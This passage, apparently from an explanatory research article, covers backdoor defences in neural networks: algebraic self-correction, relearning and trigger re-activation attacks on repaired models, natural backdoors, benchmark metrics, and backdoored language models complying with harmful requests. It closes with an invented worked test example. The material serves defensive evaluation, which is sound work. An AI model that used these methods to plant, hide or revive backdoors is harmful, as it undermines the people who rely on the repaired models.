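Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input, such as y = 3x + 2, and the attacker has made the model output 0 at x = 5. The defender runs the model on two other inputs, x = 1 and x = 3, and gets 5 and 11. The line through these two points gives the correct output at x = 5, which is 17. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median protects against occasional corrupted outputs.

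With many input features, the defender picks random pairs of points that lie on a line with the input, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The attacker can't have corrupted many such points without making the model visibly inaccurate. The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features. However, it magnifies small errors, and in the basic version the factor is roughly proportional to the number of features. A similar method works for polynomials but magnifies errors much more.

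Another method produces a whole clean model. Any yes-or-no function of a string of bits is a weighted sum of patterns, each depending on whether an odd number of particular bits are 1. If the true function uses only patterns with substantial weights, an accurate model must contain those patterns too, even if it has a backdoor. The defender extracts the list of patterns from the suspect model and estimates their weights from trusted examples. The resulting model is essentially the same whether or not there was a backdoor. The method works for functions that depend on only a few bits and for shallow decision trees.

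These methods have two main requirements. The suspect model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a small test set. The correct answers must also nearly follow a linear, polynomial or similarly simple rule, over a distribution of inputs that the defender knows and the attacker can't control. Nobody has shown that recognising a bird in a photograph, or answering a question in English, fits such a rule. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

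When their requirements hold, these methods give a much stronger guarantee than adversarial training does. Unlike adversarial repair, they don't have to find anything that acts like the trigger. They also avoid a weakness of randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input. An attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of that input, since very few ordinary inputs fall there.

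### Has recent cryptanalysis weakened the proofs?

The negative results depend on certain problems remaining hard to solve. In 2026, AI models helped to attack several cryptographic schemes, but none of the attacks published so far undermines the proofs.

Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. The signature-based backdoor doesn't need any particular signature scheme, so an attacker could use a different one.

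Later quantum algorithms for module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure, are more relevant to the assumptions behind the hidden random patterns. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The backdoor proofs also rely on lattice problems without that extra structure.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are harder to assess, because the companies did not name the algorithms affected. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Those standards include signature schemes that an attacker could use for a backdoor. It is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect any of the assumptions behind known obfuscation methods.

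## How can one tell whether a backdoor is gone or only hidden?

A low attack success rate on the original trigger doesn't show that a repair removed the backdoor. In experiments from 2024, repaired image models that had almost stopped responding to their triggers regained their backdoors after brief training on ten or fewer poisoned images. A backdoored model may also respond to a slightly different trigger, or have triggers that nobody planted. Tests for these problems need a clean model for comparison, because some attacks that seem to revive a backdoor also work on clean models.

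### Relearning from a few images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a ResNet-18 by poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10, then repaired it in several ways. They trained each repaired network for five more epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned. They used so few poisoned images because even a clean network starts to learn the trigger patch from about ten.

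One control was a network that had never been poisoned. The other was a poisoned network after exact purification, in which a defender who knows the trigger trains the network on triggered images with correct labels. The table shows attack success before and after the extra training.

| Network | Patch (5 poisoned images) | Blended noise (1 image) | Clean-label attack (2 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
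| Never poisoned | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| Exact purification | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% → 100% | 5.77% → 100% | 2.49% → 99.29% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.24% → 100% | 0.30% → 54.93% | 0.92% → 97.92% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 1.14% → 3.90% | 1.67% → 2.69% | 4.92% → 8.31% |

Before the extra training, the I-BAU network looked about as safe as the two controls. Training on a single poisoned image then fully restored the blended backdoor. The clean network learned very little from the same image, so the I-BAU network must have kept something of the backdoor.

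To see what the repairs had left behind, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired networks:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_repaired

With ordinary repairs, attack success tended to rise above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored network, whereas with exact purification it stayed low until that share passed 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs leave a network too close to the backdoored one, so a little training can undo them.

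Path-aware minimisation, the researchers' own method, is meant to move the repaired network further from the backdoored one. At each step, it computes the gradient for a network partway back towards the backdoored one, where the backdoor is more active, and uses that gradient to update the repaired network. The method relies on a reconstructed trigger. The paper says average attack success after relearning stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets, but its results give 7.48% for Tiny ImageNet. The researchers also chose the step size separately for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender facing an unknown trigger couldn't do.

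### Changing the trigger

Relearning requires access to the weights, although a user could accidentally cause it by fine-tuning a repaired model on poisoned data. An attacker without that access can still change the trigger.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for one small change to triggered images, at most 0.05 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, that would make the triggers work again. After shared adversarial unlearning on CIFAR-10, the original triggers succeeded 2.09% of the time on average. The altered triggers succeeded 91.48% of the time if the attacker could read the model's weights, and 43.23% if they could only query it.

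Most of the attack's success on repaired CIFAR-10 networks probably came from ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples, because the same search with access to the weights also succeeded 85.00% of the time on clean networks. The average for all the repaired networks was 93.92%. For I-BAU, it was 84.77%, no higher than for a clean network. The evidence that the backdoor survived is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the attack succeeded 71.04% of the time on repaired networks and 39.76% on clean ones.

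Zhu and colleagues also looked for traces of the backdoor in the neurons that respond most to the trigger. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were to those of the backdoored network, and calculated

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

The score, averaged over layers, is 0 for a clean network and 1 for the backdoored one. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored network is 0.7 for the repaired network and 0.4 for a clean one, that layer scores 0.5. I-BAU and shared unlearning had relatively low scores, which the researchers attribute to the methods' resemblance to adversarial training. A defender can't calculate this score for an unknown backdoor, because it requires the trigger and a clean network.

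Min and colleagues designed a different attack that changes each triggered image separately. It raised attack success on repaired networks by an average of 66.13 percentage points but rarely worked on clean ones. Their first version also fooled clean networks, so they added a penalty for changes that also fooled a network after exact purification. The difference between repaired and clean networks is therefore partly a result of the penalty. Still, changes that work on repaired networks but not on clean ones are good evidence that part of the backdoor remains.

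Testers should also count correct classifications. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) compared three repairs on traffic signs under a re-activation attack. Shared unlearning kept the most signs out of the attacker's class, but the networks classified a similar number of signs correctly after all three repairs.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Natural backdoors are common even in models trained on clean data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 of them in 56 downloaded models. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of the validation images to the same class. In a text classifier, the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on about 90% of film reviews.

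The researchers also searched five ImageNet networks adversarially trained against perturbations limited in total length (an ℓ2 budget) rather than at each pixel. At small budgets, the search still found patches that worked more than 70% of the time. At a budget of 5, the patches it found were too large to count as valid triggers, but clean accuracy was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary network.

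Feature-level triggers change a picture's internal representation and turn the result back into a picture, somewhat like a change of style. Their success fell to 20.00% at a perturbation budget of 1, where clean accuracy was 70.43%, but was 60.00% at a budget of 3. With only one network at each budget, these results don't establish that stronger training makes natural backdoors worse. A better search might also have found a more successful trigger at a budget of 1, whereas the 60% comes from a trigger that works. Still, training against larger perturbations doesn't guarantee fewer natural backdoors.

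Repair may create new triggers. In *TROJANZOO* (2020), Pang, Zhang and colleagues trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 network to ignore its trigger. Before the repair, a scanner found a small, effective trigger only for the attacker's class. Afterwards, it found one for each of the ten classes, with about 94% success. The paper doesn't show the same scan for a clean network after the same training, so the training alone could be the cause.

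### What the benchmarks measure

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four image datasets. Their measures include clean accuracy, attack success and the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly. They combine the first two into a defence effectiveness rating:

DER = [ max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1 ] / 2

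If attack success falls from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy falls by two percentage points, the rating is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.94. The rating would be the same even if the backdoor returned after one poisoned image. The benchmark includes I-BAU and shared adversarial unlearning but not plain adversarial training.

The rating also does not penalise any rise in clean accuracy, and Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that some of these rises have nothing to do with removing a backdoor. For three attacks, BackdoorBench never lowers the learning rate during training, which leaves the backdoored networks less accurate than they could be, and fine-tuning then improves them. The researchers ran the same repairs on nearly identical "twins" with at most ten poisoned images and no working backdoor. Three repairs based on fine-tuning raised the twins' accuracy by 1.84 points on average with the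 WaNet settings, but lowered it by 0.78 points with a normal learning-rate schedule.

The older TROJANZOO benchmark includes adversarial training of a finished model. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of seven attacks to about 10%, and of an eighth to zero. A clean ten-class model would also show about 10% attack success if the test counts images that already belong to the target class. Clean accuracy fell by 10 to 11 points, and the training took almost five hours, compared with 35 minutes for pruning and fine-tuning. An attack that Pang and colleagues adapted to the defence worked better than the original version.

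*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight attacks and seven defences on language models and found the defences largely ineffective. The repairs it reviews include perturbing a model's embeddings, which is closely related to latent adversarial training. It measures attack success with and without the trigger, which is important when a model already misbehaves. Backdoored versions of Mistral-7B complied with harmful requests 88.88% of the time with a trigger and 57.63% of the time without one.

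*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, although the review's introduction says papers almost never do this. Few reported running time, and most didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model. In the researchers' own tests on the full ImageNet dataset, only one defence, which filters the data before training, both stopped the attacks and kept accuracy high. I-BAU severely reduced accuracy.

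### Testing one repaired model

Suppose a team wants to test a repair that uses adversarial pixel changes. It trains one traffic-sign classifier with the yellow-square backdoor and a second one on the same data without the poison, then repairs both. Because the team planted the backdoor, it knows the trigger, which it would not know for a suspect model from elsewhere. The experiment therefore tests the repair method, and the results may not hold for a different backdoor.

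All the results below are invented. Each figure is the share of signs that the model puts in the attacker's class.

| Test | Repaired model | Repaired twin |
|---|---|---|
| Original yellow square | 1% | 1% |
| Larger, tilted square | 34% | 4% |
| Separate model with a blended backdoor | 2% | 1% |
| Separate model with a warping backdoor | 71% | 2% |
| Small change to the trigger, found by search | 88% | 81% |
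| Original square, after relearning from five images | 93% | 3% |

The larger square trigger works much more often on the repaired model than on the twin, so the repair has blocked one version of the trigger without removing the backdoor. If both rates had been low, the result would apply only to the sizes and angles tested. The team should also count how many answers each model gets right.

The team fixes the repair's settings before testing it on two held-out trigger types, blended and warping. The repair works against the blended backdoor but fails against the warping one, as one might expect from a search that changes only pixel values. Even a low attack success rate on both wouldn't show that the repair works against other types, such as a trigger that changes the picture's style.

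In the adaptive attack, the searched change succeeds 88% of the time on the repaired model and 81% on the twin. The seven-point gap is only weak evidence of a remaining backdoor, though the model is unsafe either way. A low success rate would mean little unless the same attack worked well on an undefended model. The team should also let an attacker who knows the repair choose the backdoor before training, which would be a warp given the results in this table.

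**Relearning.** Training on five images restores the backdoor in the repaired model but produces almost no backdoor in the twin, which is strong evidence that the repair left the backdoor partly intact. The team should repeat the test with more images until the twin also starts to learn the trigger, after which the comparison is no longer useful. If the repaired model had stayed at 3%, the team could say that this trigger is hard to restore by this kind of training, but not that the model has no other triggers.

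**Random perturbations.** The team repairs another copy using random pixel changes of the same size, with settings that give the same clean accuracy, as Gao and colleagues did for training from scratch. Suppose the original square then succeeds 6% of the time before relearning and 94% after. Compared with random changes, the adversarial search would have lowered the success rate before relearning by five points but barely changed the rate after it. This control measures what the search adds, but can't show whether a backdoor remains.

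**Clean accuracy.** If the repaired model loses 0.7 points and the twin loses 0.6, the repair would cause nearly all of that loss in any model. The average may still hide serious damage to individual classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair on CIFAR-100 that cut attack success to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, while the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points. The team should therefore compare accuracy on every type of sign before and after the repair, though even high accuracy in every class would not show whether the backdoor is gone.

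The team times the repair and ordinary fine-tuning on the same hardware, including the time spent choosing settings. If the repair takes 40 minutes and fine-tuning takes five, the team can judge whether the extra protection is worth another 35 minutes for this classifier. It would need to time both again for a much larger model.
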